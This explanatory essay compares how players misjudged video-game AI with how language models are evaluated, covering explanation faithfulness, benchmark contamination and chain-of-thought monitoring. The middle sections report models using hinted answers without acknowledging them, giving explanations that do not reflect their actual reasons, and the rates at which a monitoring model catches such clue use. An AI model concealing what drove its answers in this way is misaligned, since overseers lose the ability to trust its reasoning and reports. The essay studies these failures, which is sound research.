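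Players therefore credited the enemies with strategic aims they did not have, while overlooking a rule that the enemies followed. If the cause were only a general tendency to see minds in machines, players would have noticed the Grunts' rule and invented a charitable reason for the pause. They seem instead to have judged the enemies by how hard they were to beat, how much of their behaviour was visible and how polished it looked. Each of these is somewhat related to ability, which is why people use them, but a studio can improve any of them without changing the program that makes the decisions.

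Tougher opponents can seem more intelligent only if players notice that they are tougher. In *The Illusion of Intelligence*, the enemies' toughness was obvious to anyone shooting at them. In a later study, *What You See Is Not What You Get* (2017), players faced two dozen AI opponents in a turn-based strategy game, ranked them for difficulty, realism and fun, and explained what they thought each one's strategy was. The opponents that used complex techniques often achieved higher scores, but players found them no more difficult, realistic or fun than much simpler ones. The opponent they considered most realistic used a Monte Carlo method, which relies on random sampling, and was arguably the least human-like. The players ranked realism rather than intelligence, so the study does not contradict the Halo result, but it does show that players can fail to notice an opponent's real advantage.

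A fair comparison of two decision programs would need to keep the enemies' visible traits the same. Bungie could have put an old and a new program into enemies with equal health, weapons and animations, placed them in the same level, and randomly assigned players to one version or the other. Even then, a better program might win more fights and earn higher ratings just for being harder to beat, so the designers would also have needed to check how the enemies behaved in situations nobody had set up for them. Language models also differ in visible ways, such as tone and layout, which can influence how people vote on Chatbot Arena, a site that ranks models by users' votes.

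## F.E.A.R., whose soldiers seemed to work as a team

Halo's enemies showed their decisions through gestures and shouts. The soldiers in F.E.A.R., a shooting game that Monolith Productions released in 2005, also talked to each other. They called out the player's position, gave orders and asked wounded comrades how they were, and players admired them for fighting as a team. Jeff Orkin, the game's only AI programmer, explained in *Three States and a Plan* (2006) that the soldiers had some real skill and that their dialogue made them seem to have more.

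### From state machines to plans

Most games of the time controlled their characters with finite state machines, which are sets of states with rules for moving between them. Wardrip-Fruin (2008), in *EP 6.2*, gives the example of a character with a telephone. The phone sits on the table until it rings, and then the character picks it up and says hello. If the caller wants the character, they talk. If the caller wants the character's sister, the character calls her name. Then the phone goes back on the table. This is easy to write, but if the author adds caller ID, call waiting and a fire in the building, each new state needs rules connecting it to many of the others, and there are soon too many rules to keep track of.

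In an earlier Monolith game, No One Lives Forever 2, Orkin gave each goal its own state machine to keep the machines small. But the machines shared no information. Only the machine for working tracked whether a character was sitting at a desk, so if the player shot him there, he finished his work, stood up, pushed in his chair and then fell to the floor.

The state machine in F.E.A.R. has just three states. One moves the character to a place, another plays an animation, and the third is a variation on the second. Orkin points out that game characters only ever move and play animations. Taking cover, for example, means going somewhere and playing a crouching animation. The hard part is choosing where to go and what to play, and in F.E.A.R. a planner makes those choices.

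A planner starts with a goal, a condition that should become true, and searches for a sequence of actions that will make it true. Every action has preconditions, which must hold before a character can perform it, and effects, which hold afterwards. Firing requires a loaded gun and reloading produces one, so the planner can put reloading before firing even though nobody specified that order. Orkin adapted the method from STRIPS, a planning program from around 1970 that helped control a robot called Shakey. He also weighted the actions so that the planner would choose some plans over others.

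Orkin gives a small example in *Agent Architecture Considerations for Real-Time Planning in Games*. A soldier with a loaded gun has the goal of killing the player. The action Attack would achieve this at a cost of 5. AttackFromCover would achieve it at a cost of 1, but the soldier must already be in cover. A third action, GotoNode, takes him there and also costs 1.

The planner finds the lowest-cost sequence of actions with A*, a search algorithm that games usually use to find routes across a map. It searches backwards from the goal. At each step, it adds each unfinished plan's cost so far to an estimate of the remaining cost, here the number of unmet conditions, and extends the plan with the lowest total.

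| Plan so far | Cost so far | Conditions unmet | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 (player dead) | 1 |
| Attack | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| AttackFromCover | 1 | 1 (soldier in cover) | 2 |
| GotoNode, then AttackFromCover | 2 | 0 | 2 |

Attack is already a complete plan, but its total is 5, so the planner first extends AttackFromCover. Adding GotoNode meets the missing condition and completes that plan with a total of 2. The soldier runs to cover and shoots from there. If his gun were empty, either plan would also need reloading, which would raise the totals to 3 and 6, and the planner would still choose cover. If he had no cover to go to, he would use Attack instead.

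If Orkin had left Attack at the standard cost of 1, the soldier would have stood in the open and fired. Orkin wrote that he wanted the soldiers to "value their lives", and a player who sees one run for cover may well think that he does. In this example, the soldier runs for cover because Attack has a cost of 5 instead of 1.

### The door and the window

Planning is most useful when something goes wrong. In Orkin's example, a soldier sees the player in a nearby office and plans to run in and attack at close range. The player slams the door and holds it shut. The soldier's route no longer works, so he makes a new plan and kicks the door. It stays shut, so the program records in the soldier's memory that he cannot get through it and leaves the door out when it next looks for a route to the player. The soldier runs around the side of the office, dives through the window and attacks.

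Nobody scripted this sequence, but people wrote each action in it, and Monolith's level designers filled the rooms with furniture to hide behind, windows to dive through and several ways in. The soldier finds a window because a designer put one there. He could also get around a blocked door in a building that Orkin had never seen, provided it had another entrance. This generality is very limited, since it extends only to new arrangements of things the program already represents.

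The planner sometimes surprised Orkin too. He noticed soldiers turning their heads to watch grenades land some way off, which he had not intended. They had a goal of dealing with danger, but the actions for running away and flinching did not apply at that distance, so the planner made them look at the grenade, using an action meant for soldiers who hear a suspicious noise.

Even so, a player who saw a soldier dive through a window only once could not tell whether the move was planned. Orkin says programmers could have built any single behaviour in F.E.A.R. with older techniques, but combining them all became unmanageable. To tell a planner from a script, an observer would have to change the situation, perhaps by blocking the window as well or holding a door shut somewhere else, because a scripted soldier would need a rule for each case.

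### What the squad could do

The planner controlled individual soldiers. A separate, simpler program grouped nearby soldiers into squads, and each squad could carry out one of four behaviours at a time: get exposed members into cover, move everyone to cover closer to the player, advance in single file, or split into pairs to search an area. In the first two, one soldier fired at the player while the others moved. The squad program also avoided sending two soldiers to the same spot. It sent its instructions as goals, which a soldier could ignore if something more urgent came up, such as a grenade.

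So the soldiers did coordinate to some extent. Players also saw flanking, pincer attacks and organised retreats, but Orkin writes that Monolith "did not have any complex squad behaviors at all". If the player makes a soldier's cover useless, the squad program sends him to the nearest safe cover he knows of. If a wall stands in the way, he may have to take a back route and come out on the player's side of it. He seems to have outflanked the player, but he was only moving to cover. Similarly, soldiers seem to make a pincer attack when two of them move to closer cover that happens to lie on either side of the player.

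A soldier in F.E.A.R. who moves to free cover at the player's side and shoots from there has outflanked the player, even if nobody planned it. If the free cover were somewhere else, the soldier would go there instead. The move therefore doesn't show that the squad understands flanking or would do it again where it would help.

The soldiers also had little time to reveal their limits. Wardrip-Fruin mentions that Orkin's slides for a 2006 talk put an enemy's estimated lifespan at 12.23 seconds. A soldier who kept losing his cover might look foolish running back and forth between two positions, but the player would probably kill him first.

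### Speech that came after the decision

Like Halo's designers, Orkin wanted players to notice the AI, and in *Combat Dialogue in FEAR* he summed up his approach as "If the AI didn't say it, it didn't happen." The dialogue often told players something true. Wardrip-Fruin knew that the soldiers had lost track of him when one asked "Do you see him?" and another told the first to be quiet. He considers this an answer to the Tale-Spin effect, because it let players hear about processes they would otherwise have missed.

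Other lines described things that were not happening. When a soldier was the last survivor of his squad, he called for reinforcements, but no code sent any. The level contained more enemies, so the player soon met some and assumed they were the reinforcements. Before the game's release, Monolith's staff had promised in GameSpot's *F.E.A.R. Designer Diary #2* that a soldier pinned behind cover might "call for backup", which was literally true.

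A soldier who stays put under fire looks stupid, so Monolith had him shout "I've got nowhere to go!", which makes him sound as if he has considered moving and found no better position. The line may be accurate, because the program kept a list of the cover each soldier knew about, and that list could be empty. But he would have stayed put without the line, so an explanation can be true without helping to produce the behaviour it explains.

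The squad program first decided what the soldiers would do, and the game then chose lines of dialogue to match. The soldiers would have moved the same way without the dialogue. One player wrote on a forum that the soldiers not only gave each other orders but "actually DO what they're told". They were obeying instructions, but from the squad program rather than the soldier who was shouting. In a comment on Wardrip-Fruin's draft, Orkin described the chatter as "an effect layered on top of a centralized squad controller".

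Players could occasionally notice that the soldiers' speech was separate from their actions. Orkin attached the lines to the code by hand, and making soldiers say the right things took much trial and error. At one point, a soldier might ask a comrade "What's your status?" just after an explosion had blown off the comrade's limbs. Still, the illusion mostly worked. Game developers remember F.E.A.R. for its planner, but Orkin reports that reviewers and players on forums were more impressed by the squads, which ran on a simpler program.

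A system's account of its behaviour may therefore fit the behaviour perfectly without having caused it. A good fit is weak evidence that the account caused the behaviour if a person or process chose the account to fit.

### Explanations that models give for their answers

A language model will usually give a reason for its answer if asked. Researchers call the reason faithful if it reflects what actually led to the answer. Orkin could check his soldiers' lines against the code, but nobody can yet read a large model that way, so researchers change something in the question and see whether the answer changes as the reason implies it should.

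Mayne, Kang and colleagues did this with 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026). For example, a model would read a description of a patient, judge whether the patient had heart disease and explain its judgment. Five other models would then try to predict its answer for a similar patient, first without the explanation and then with it. The researchers used 7,000 such pairs of questions from seven datasets on subjects such as health, business and ethics.

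The score is the share of the predictors' errors that the explanations eliminated. If predictors are right 80% of the time without an explanation and 86% with it, the explanation has removed 6 of the 20 percentage points of error, for a score of 30%. The actual scores ranged from 11% to 37%, so every model's explanations were informative on average, but most of the errors remained. Some remained because models can give different answers to the same question. For Qwen3-32B, which scored about 36%, even a predictor that always knew the model's most likely answer would have reached only 78%.

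Between about 5% and 15% of the explanations, depending on the model, led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose whether a car should go straight and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to go straight, explaining that since the numbers were equal, it would follow a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve. Someone who saw only the first answer would have had no reason to doubt this explanation.

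In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) had one AI model search another's responses for odd behaviour, propose causes and test them by editing the prompts. For example, Gemma-3-27B had to describe a short program containing a function called randomNum(max, min). With the inputs 10 and 2, the function returns whole numbers from 2 to 11, but Gemma gave the wrong range in 26 of 30 responses, typically 2 to 9. When the inputs were called a and b, with the arithmetic unchanged, it made the mistake once in 30, so the original names had caused the error.

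Karvonen and colleagues also trained models to give this kind of explanation of their own behaviour. The explanations helped weak models predict the behaviour in new cases but misled strong ones, because the explanations made confident, specific claims that were often wrong. Training a model to give better-sounding causes may therefore make its explanations more misleading to a careful reader.

It is unclear whether models know anything about themselves that an outsider could not work out, and if they do, the advantage is small. Mayne and colleagues replaced each model's explanation with one from an unrelated model that had given the same answer. The model's own explanation was more useful in all five families of models they compared, by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points. Karvonen and colleagues found no such advantage when they trained two small models to predict how prompt edits would affect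 themselves and each other. Each model predicted its own behaviour only as well as the other model did. The results could both be right, because the tests were quite different. The first used explanations from larger models, some of which could draw on reasoning they had already written, while the second asked small models for a yes or no.

### Reasoning written before the answer

Many models also write out a chain of thought, a series of reasoning steps, before they answer. Each step becomes part of the input from which the model produces the rest, so the text can affect the answer, whereas the soldiers' lines in F.E.A.R. never influenced the plan.

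A model's written reasoning need not be what produces its answer. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) distinguishes two routes from the question to the answer, one through the written reasoning and one that bypasses it. If altering the reasoning changes the answer, the model was using the reasoning. Reasoning can be very easy to follow, as F.E.A.R.'s dialogue was, without the model having used it. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) proposes ways to measure whether a person can follow the reasoning and whether it omits needed steps, and leaves faithfulness to other tests.

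Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, measured how much individual reasoning steps matter. They took solutions to mathematics problems by small Qwen3 models, restarted the model 50 times from each point in its reasoning, and counted how often it reached its original answer. In one geometry problem, the model twice suspected that it had made a mistake. The first time, it questioned the problem setup, and its chance of reaching its original answer did not change. The second time, it questioned the coordinates of point A and found a wrong sign, and the chance rose from about 52% to 94%.

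A written step can affect the answer, but the two steps look equally important on the page. Du and colleagues asked other language models to pick out the steps that mattered. The more capable ones beat a simple baseline but fell well short of the best result the measurements allowed. Du and colleagues also found that at least one step almost always clearly changed the odds on the hardest problems, while this happened less often on easy ones. On an easy problem, the model may have been headed for the same answer whatever it wrote.

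In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in two much larger models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B. They trained a probe, a small program that reads a model's internal activity and predicts its final answer, and compared it with another language model that was given only the reasoning written so far. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test that relies mostly on recall, the probe could often identify the answer long before the other model could infer it from the text. One question asked what "New World Order" meant. The probe predicted R1's answer with more than 90% confidence before R1 had written anything. R1 then wrote that it needed to recall the term, and went through all four options three times.

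On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the probe and the reader of the text improved together. Boppana and colleagues measured the difference between their rates of improvement, where zero means the rates were equal. For R1, the difference was 0.417 on MMLU and 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond. The contrast between the two benchmarks was weaker for GPT-OSS, with 0.435 on MMLU and 0.227 on GPQA-Diamond.

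The probe alone doesn't prove that the model had already settled on its answer, because it may only have predicted what the model was going to conclude. Boppana and colleagues also interrupted the models and made them answer at once. On MMLU, these early answers often matched the final ones, so the rest of the reasoning had made little difference to the choice.

Some evidence also supported the other side. R1 reconsidered, backtracked or had a sudden realisation about twice as often per step when the probe was not highly confident throughout. Its expressions of doubt therefore tended to accompany real uncertainty, although they did not reliably appear at the moment the probe's prediction shifted.

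The strongest case for reading a model's reasoning comes from METR, which evaluates AI models. Anthropic had given its models hard questions along with clues to the answers, and found that they often used a clue without mentioning it. METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025) argues that these clues were too simple. A model can use "the answer is A" without writing anything down, so its failure to mention the clue shows little about what it could hide in a harder task.

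METR chose mathematics problems that the models could not solve and whose answers they could not easily guess. It wrote 131 clues, some of which took work to interpret. One hid the answer in a note about a code change, giving it as 4,002 plus the number of characters in a Latin phrase. METR examined 21,272 runs in which the model could not have used the clue without written reasoning. It found only three in which the model plausibly neither showed its main steps nor mentioned the clue.

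METR then gave another model the problem, the reasoning and the answer, but not the clue, and asked whether the first model had used one. The second model caught 99.3% of the runs that used a clue and correctly cleared 96.2% of those that did not. It did almost as well with the simplest clues, which the models often didn't mention. Presumably a correct answer is suspicious when the reasoning doesn't adequately solve the problem.

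These figures depend on choices METR made. The models usually ignored the clues, so METR wrote a rather unnatural prompt to get the models to use them, which may also have made the models more open about doing so. METR also counted a run as faithful if the reasoning showed the main steps, even if the model claimed to have seen the numbers in a dream. When METR also required the model to acknowledge the clue, the models were not reliably faithful, even with complex clues. METR accepts that nobody should take everything in a chain of thought at face value, and asks only whether it contains enough information to monitor a model.

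Even a very good detector would raise many false alarms if the behaviour it was meant to detect were rare. Suppose a model used a forbidden clue in 100 of 10,000 runs. At METR's rates, the detector would catch 99 of them but also flag about 376 of the other 9,900 runs, so roughly four in five of its alarms would be false. Someone would then have to check the flagged runs another way, such as by removing the clue and seeing whether the model could still solve the problem.

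## Alien: Isolation and AlphaStar, which had advantages the audience could not see

METR could take a clue away from a model because METR had supplied the clue. An evaluator who doesn't know that a system has had help cannot run that check. Game developers often give computer-controlled characters information or resources that players never see, as Kohan 2's developers did.

In Alien: Isolation (2014), a horror game by the studio Creative Assembly, the player creeps around a space station trying to avoid a single alien. The player can distract it or scare it off but not kill it, and it usually kills the player with one blow. Andy Bray, the game's lead AI programmer, described how the alien worked in a 2016 talk, which AI and Games' *The Perfect Organism* recounts in detail.

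### The director and the alien

Two programs share control of the alien. One, called the director, always has the player's position. The other moves the alien's body and has to find the player through simulated senses. It responds to footsteps, gunshots and, at very short range, the player's motion tracker. It can also detect someone walking close behind it.

The director keeps a "menace gauge", an estimate of how much pressure the player is under. The gauge rises when the alien is a short walk away, when the player can see it, or when it shows up close on the motion tracker and could arrive quickly. When the gauge peaks, the director sends the alien to another area or into the air vents so the player can recover and make progress. If the gauge then stays low long enough, the director gives the alien the player's rough location.

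Suppose the player is hiding silently in a locker several rooms away, where the alien can't sense them. The director sends the alien to that part of the station, where it visits one spot after another, sometimes doubling back. The designers added the doubling back to make the alien look as if it doubted itself. To the player, the alien appears to have worked out where to look and to be checking carefully. It does have to search the area, but the director chose that area for it.

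Creative Assembly called the intended effect "psychopathic serendipity", meaning that the alien always happens to be in the right place. Lead designer Gary Napper told PCGamesN (*How Creative Assembly designed Alien*, 2014) that the designers could also adjust how much the alien hunted and how often the player saw it in each part of the game.

AI and Games says the alien never cheats, because it has to find the player itself. Some players disagreed. Švelch, in *Should the Monster Play Fair?*, studied what they wrote on three internet forums before and after Bray's talk. Some called the alien "psychic", and others thought an invisible tether tied it to the player. Others believed it teleported, but Bray says it does so only twice in the game, to appear in cutscenes.

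About a week after the game came out, one player argued that something had to be sending the alien towards the player from time to time, because otherwise the two would meet much less often. This was nearly right. Frequent meetings are good evidence of hidden information because any single meeting could be luck or clever searching, but a creature that relied on its senses could hardly be lucky so often. The argument attracted little attention on the forums.

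The alien also seems to learn. A player who keeps hiding in lockers may find that it starts looking inside them, because the game locks some of the alien's behaviours at the start and unlocks them when certain things happen. Napper admitted this before the release, in a talk covered by MCV's *18 things we learned about Alien*: "We say it learns, but that's not quite true." Some behaviours unlock at fixed points in the story if the player hasn't triggered them by then, so the alien can pick up a new habit without any experience that would explain it. Players objected to the alien having information it had not earned, but Švelch found no complaints about the imitation of learning.

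### Discounts in Civilization

In the turn-based strategy series Civilization, each player builds a civilization over thousands of years, and the computer plays the rivals. On the harder levels, the computer players get discounts on units, buildings and technologies, and on the easiest levels they pay extra. Soren Johnson, the lead designer of Civilization IV, explained why in *Our Cheatin’ Hearts*, a 2009 column in Game Developer magazine. He wrote that a computer player facing the same problems as a human often has to cheat just to compete. A real-time game at least puts the human under time pressure, but in Civilization people can think about a turn for as long as they like.

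A computer player that paid 20% less for everything could buy 25% more every turn with the same income. It might then beat a human who had planned better, and someone who saw only the result would credit the computer with the better plan.

Players rarely minded the discounts, which were too small to notice on any one turn. They were much angrier when computer players in the original game received whole units out of sight or instantly completed a Wonder, one of the great buildings that civilizations race to finish. Players also complained about some behaviour that was fair. In Civilization III, computer players sold technologies to poor neighbours for whatever gold they had, as good human players did. To the humans this looked like a conspiracy against them, so for the next game Johnson's team deliberately made the computer players worse at trading with one another.

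Johnson's other example is Puzzle Quest, in which the player and the computer take turns matching coloured pieces. New pieces fall in from off the screen, and about 2% of the time three of them match and score by themselves. Over 50 drops, the computer has about a 64% chance of at least one free score (1 − 0.98^50). Many players were convinced that it cheated, although the developers had repeatedly promised that it did not. Players' suspicions are therefore a poor guide to hidden advantages, since they overlooked a large advantage that was given a little at a time but suspected one here that did not exist.

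### AlphaStar's first matches

StarCraft II is a strategy game too, but it runs in real time, so a faster player can beat one with a better plan. Each side gathers resources, builds bases and commands an army, and sees enemy units only when its own units are near them. DeepMind, Google's AI company, trained a program called AlphaStar to imitate human games and then had it play against many versions of itself. In December 2018 it beat two professionals, Dario "TLO" Wünsch and Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz, winning all five games against each.

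DeepMind's announcement, *AlphaStar* (January 2019), reported that the program was slower than the players it had beaten. It averaged 277 actions a minute, compared with 390 for MaNa and 678 for TLO, and took about a third of a second to react. DeepMind concluded that AlphaStar had won by making better decisions, not by clicking faster or having a better view.

Critics disputed both points. A human player sees one part of the map in detail and has to move a camera to see another. AlphaStar received a list of all the units it was allowed to see, wherever they were. DeepMind replied that AlphaStar still switched its attention about 30 times a minute, much as the professionals did. But it did not have to use any actions to look around, and it could follow fights on opposite sides of the map at once.

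The average speeds were misleading too, because they counted every action equally. Korzekwa (2019) went through the recordings for *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans* and found that, in the second game against MaNa, AlphaStar's fastest five seconds were at a rate of 495 actions a minute and MaNa's at 615. MaNa reached that speed early in the game by switching between groups of units without giving them new orders, whereas AlphaStar reached its top speed in battle, when nearly every action was a precise order to a particular unit. Korzekwa also tried adding a lot of pointless clicking to his own play, which raised his average from 50 to 130 actions a minute without making him any better.

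Korzekwa then looked at 15 recorded games between professionals. He could not say with confidence that any player exceeded 400 to 450 useful actions a minute in combat, and one had won with a combat peak of 215. AlphaStar's combat peak was close to 500 or higher in each of its wins over MaNa. Korzekwa concluded that AlphaStar probably won through speed, but he was cautious because he is not an expert player, had to judge for himself which moments counted as combat, and used software that mistimed some events by a few seconds. Other estimates of AlphaStar's speed were higher. *Did AlphaStar just click faster* links to an analysis that found five-second bursts of more than 1,000 actions a minute.

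A few days later, DeepMind added a clarification to its announcement that TLO's keyboard technique had inflated his actions-per-minute figure, and that AlphaStar's bursts of effective actions were sometimes faster than either player's.

DeepMind also trained a version that had to move a camera, and MaNa beat a prototype of it in a live match on the day of the announcement. That one game cannot show whether the earlier versions won because they could see the whole map. The prototype had trained for only seven days, half as long as the programs that beat MaNa. Korzekwa notes that those programs had won 94% of their games against the less-trained ones that played TLO, so the missing week may have mattered a great deal. MaNa also won by exploiting a blatant mistake in how the prototype handled its units, and the earlier versions may have had the same weakness without anyone finding it in five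 games.

In DeepMind's internal ratings, however, the camera version was almost as strong as the one without a camera. But these ratings came from games against other versions of AlphaStar, which might not use the tactics MaNa used.

### The version with tighter limits

*Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, 2019) described a later version of AlphaStar, which DeepMind had tested on the game's European server that summer. Opponents had agreed that they might meet the program, but it played under anonymous accounts. DeepMind had consulted professional players, including TLO, and staff of Blizzard, the game's maker, when it set the program's limits.

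| | Matches of December 2018 | Final online test, 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| View | All visible units on the map | Some details and actions only within a movable camera view |
| Limit on actions | Looser | At most 22 in 5 seconds |
| Races (sides with different units) | One | All three |
| Maps | One | Four |
| Opponents | Two professionals, one not playing his usual race | High-ranking players on the server |
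| Result | 10 wins in 10 games | 61 wins in 90 games |

AlphaStar's ratings were 6,275, 6,048 and 5,835 for the three races. These ratings put it in Grandmaster, the highest league, and above 99.8% of about 90,000 ranked players. With its best race, it averaged slightly more effective actions a minute than human players (187 against 165), but its peak rate was far lower than theirs (587 against 1,814).

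This showed that a program could reach the top league without seeing everything at once and without the combat bursts of the first matches. It did not show that the original winners would have beaten MaNa under the same limits. As a check on their method, Vinyals and colleagues also calculated TLO's rating from his recent games and got 6,334. Their model bases the chance of winning on the difference between two ratings divided by 568, which would give AlphaStar about a 46% chance of beating him in a game with its best race and about 19% with its worst. The earlier version had beaten him in all five of their games, although he was not playing the race he specialises in.

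Vinyals and colleagues also measured how some of the limits affected AlphaStar's play. Early in training, when AlphaStar had learned only by imitating people, the camera limit reduced its win rate against the game's strongest standard computer opponent from 96% to 87%. In a separate experiment, they trained programs under different speed limits and rated them in games against other versions of AlphaStar. Halving the speed limit hardly changed the rating, from 1,540 to 1,536, but cutting it to a tenth reduced the rating to 1,145. Removing the limit also lowered the rating, to 1,392, possibly because the program practised fine control of its units at the expense of strategy. All the opponents were programs, so the speed experiment does not show how much speed had helped AlphaStar against MaNa.

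Some objections remained. TLO said that the new version did not feel superhuman and that playing it felt very fair, but he was a co-author of the paper. AlphaStar still received a list of units instead of a picture, never misclicked, and could select units anywhere on the map. Vinyals and colleagues acknowledged that there is no accepted definition of fairness in such matches. Some players who identified its accounts and watched the recordings thought certain actions would be nearly impossible for a person, according to Scientific American's *AI Beats Top Human Players at Strategy Game StarCraft II*.

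Dave Churchill, an AI researcher in Canada, told Scientific American that AlphaStar was the strongest StarCraft program so far but still had weaknesses, for example against strategies it had not seen before. The online test was not designed to find these weaknesses. Opponents did not know they were playing AlphaStar, so they could not study it and come back with a plan. Korzekwa had seen recordings of a player, apparently AlphaStar, walling itself into its own base or sticking with a failing strategy.

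AlphaStar's ten wins over professionals are therefore evidence of different abilities depending on what it could see and how fast it could act, neither of which appears in the score. A language model's result may likewise depend on conditions the score doesn't show, such as how long the model could work, whether it could search the web, and how much its harness did for it. In NetHack and Pokémon, for example, people wrote part of the skill.

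### When the hidden advantage is the test itself

A model may also have seen the test questions during training. This contamination can happen without any intention to cheat, because developers collect much of their training data from the web, where people post and discuss test questions. Evaluators can avoid it by using held-out tasks, like those in ARC-AGI-3. With a public test, they have to look for signs of contamination, usually without being able to search the training data, much as players tried to work out how the alien kept finding them.

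One method is to rewrite the questions, for example by changing the names and numbers in a mathematics problem but keeping the steps needed to solve it. If the model does much worse on the new version, it was probably remembering some of the answers. The new numbers may also make the problem harder, so the evaluator should check whether people, or models that are unlikely to have seen the original, do worse too. As Chollet noted of new levels in a familiar game, passing shows only that the model can handle similar problems.

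Another method is to test the model on questions written after the developer finished collecting the training data. A much lower score on these than on equally hard older questions suggests contamination. But later models may soon be trained on the new questions too, and a model that can search the web may find the answers anyway.

The most direct sign that a model has seen a test question is verbatim recall. The evaluator shows the model the beginning of the question and asks it to continue. If the model reproduces the rest word for word, and the wording is too particular to guess, it has almost certainly seen the question. Failure is much weaker evidence that it hasn't, because a model can remember an answer without being able to recite the question.

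*Reasoning or Memorization?*, a 2025 paper, tested whether language models could complete partial questions from an older mathematics benchmark and a newer one. The researchers gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small model released in 2024, the first 60% of each question in MATH-500, a public set of 500 problems. It completed 54.6% of the questions exactly and, from the same partial text, gave the right answer to 53.6%. Llama3.1-8B, a model of similar size, completed only 3.8%, so the endings were not easy to guess. On a set of problems compiled after Qwen2.5's release, Qwen completed none.

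This contamination had already misled researchers. Several groups had reported that Qwen2.5 got better at mathematics through trial and reward even when the rewards were random or wrong. *Reasoning or Memorization?* repeated the training with newly generated arithmetic problems that the model could not have seen, and only correct rewards produced steady improvement. The random rewards had probably helped the model retrieve answers it already had.

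The evidence is less clear for programming. SWE-bench Verified is a test in which models fix real problems reported by users of open-source software. *The SWE-Bench Illusion*, also from 2025, tested whether models could identify the file that needed changing from the text of a report alone, without seeing the code or a list of files. The highest accuracy was 76% on SWE-bench Verified, but no more than 53% on reports from projects outside the test.

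Contamination would explain the gap, but so would ordinary knowledge of the projects. SWE-bench draws on popular software, and a model that had read the code could guess the right file as an experienced contributor would, without having seen the report or its solution. That knowledge is useful to anyone working on those projects, but not to a company whose code has never been public. New reports from the same projects would help to separate the two explanations, because a model that knew the projects would still do well on them and one that had memorised the test would not.

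## Experiments in which players judged an AI by what they were told about it

People often hear about a system before they try it, from an advertisement, a review or the person running the test. Monolith, for example, described the soldiers of F.E.A.R. to the public before the game came out. An experimenter can measure how much such information affects people's judgment by keeping the system the same and changing only what they are told about it.

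### An adaptive AI that did not exist

In *The Placebo Effect in Digital Games*, Denisova and Cairns (2015) describe two experiments with Don't Starve, a game in which the player gathers food and materials to survive darkness, bad weather and monsters. They told some players that the game had adaptive AI, which would adjust the world to the player's skill. The game had no adaptive AI and generated a new world at random for every session, always with the same settings.

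In the first experiment, 21 students who hardly knew the game played it twice for 20 minutes. The experimenter described one round as having adaptive AI and the other as standard, and varied which came first. After each round, the players completed a questionnaire on immersion, or how absorbed they had been. They scored 119.9 on average after the "adaptive" round and 111.9 after the "standard" one. If the description made no difference, a gap this large would occur about 1 time in 90. The description accounted for about 28% of the variation in scores (partial eta squared = 0.283), after allowing for players who scored high or low in both rounds.

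The players also described what they thought the adaptive AI had done. One wrote that it "seemed to present me with resources as needed". Another thought it was trying to "prevent me from discovering too many things at once". A third had left a spider alone on the first night, met three that charged on the second, and concluded that the game had changed its tactics in response. Eleven players found the "adaptive" round harder and ten found it easier, and both groups attributed the difference to the AI. Garfinkel's students had made sense of random advice in much the same way. Denisova and Cairns report that all 21 believed the game had used an adaptive AI and were surprised to learn at the end that it had not, although five had answered that the game did not really adapt to them.

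People who compare two rounds may look for differences, so the second experiment used 40 new players who each played one round. The 20 who had heard about adaptive AI averaged 124.2 for immersion, and the 20 who had heard nothing averaged 116.0. The effect size fell to 0.137, mainly because this design could not allow for differences between individual players. The gap was about 8 points in both experiments, which in the second was roughly three-quarters of a standard deviation. With so few people, the true gap could plausibly be from 1 to 15 points.

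The players who had heard about adaptive AI were also more likely to agree that the game changed when they were doing too well or too badly (3.2 against 1.9 on a five-point scale), but both groups found it equally challenging. The description's effect on enjoyment is unclear, because the paper states that the informed group enjoyed the game more but prints a lower average for it (4.25 against 4.60). The difference was not statistically significant.

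The adaptive AI did not exist, so the players who described it were certainly wrong. It is rarely so clear who is wrong when people disagree about a language model. But because no version of the game had real adaptive AI, the experiments cannot show whether players would have recognised it. The uninformed group was not told about any feature, so describing a different impressive-sounding feature to the other players might have worked as well. Some players may also have given the answers they thought the experimenter wanted. Denisova and Cairns do not say how they divided the 40 players into groups, and they do not know whether the effect would wear off after more than 20 minutes.

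They recommend double-blind tests, in which neither the player nor the experimenter knows which version is which. They also note that playtesters always expect something new, whatever anyone tells them. Players in Bungie's Halo playtests would have expected this too, though the expectation should have affected both groups.

### Guessing who made a level or a move

Players also form beliefs without an experimenter's help. In *Playing the Imitation Game*, Bazzaz and Cooper (2026) analysed answers from about 140 people who each played six short levels of Super Mario Bros. or the puzzle game Sokoban. People designed half of the 60 levels, and programs generated the rest. After each level, players guessed whether a human or an AI had made it and then rated it.

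They guessed correctly 53% of the time, which is not reliably better than chance. Their ratings went with their guesses, on a scale from 1 to 5:

| Rating | Believed human-made | Believed AI-made |
|---|---|---|
| Fun | 3.72 | 2.92 |
| Well designed | 3.57 | 2.70 |
| Frustrating | 2.84 | 3.60 |
| Challenging | 3.65 | 3.88 |
| Surprising | 2.62 | 2.65 |

Whether a person or a program had actually made the level did not significantly predict any of these ratings. Bazzaz and Cooper had removed generated levels that were impossible to finish or visibly flawed, so this result does not mean that the programs usually design levels as well as people do.

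Players who thought an AI had made a level enjoyed it less, but their enjoyment may have determined their belief. They made their guesses after playing, and many gave boredom or frustration as the reason for guessing AI. Bazzaz and Cooper therefore claim only an association.

Players also drew opposite conclusions from the same evidence. When one level had an enemy right beside the starting point, one player thought that no human would ever design a game this way, while another took it for a human's joke on the player. People who played games often were more confident in their guesses but no more accurate.

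In *Turing Tests in Chess*, Eisma, Koerts and de Winter (2024) had 24 players each play eight fast games without knowing whether the opponent was a person, the chess program Stockfish at full strength, a weakened Stockfish, or Maia, a program trained on human games to make the moves a person would make. Every opponent took about ten seconds over each move, so players could not identify an opponent by its speed.

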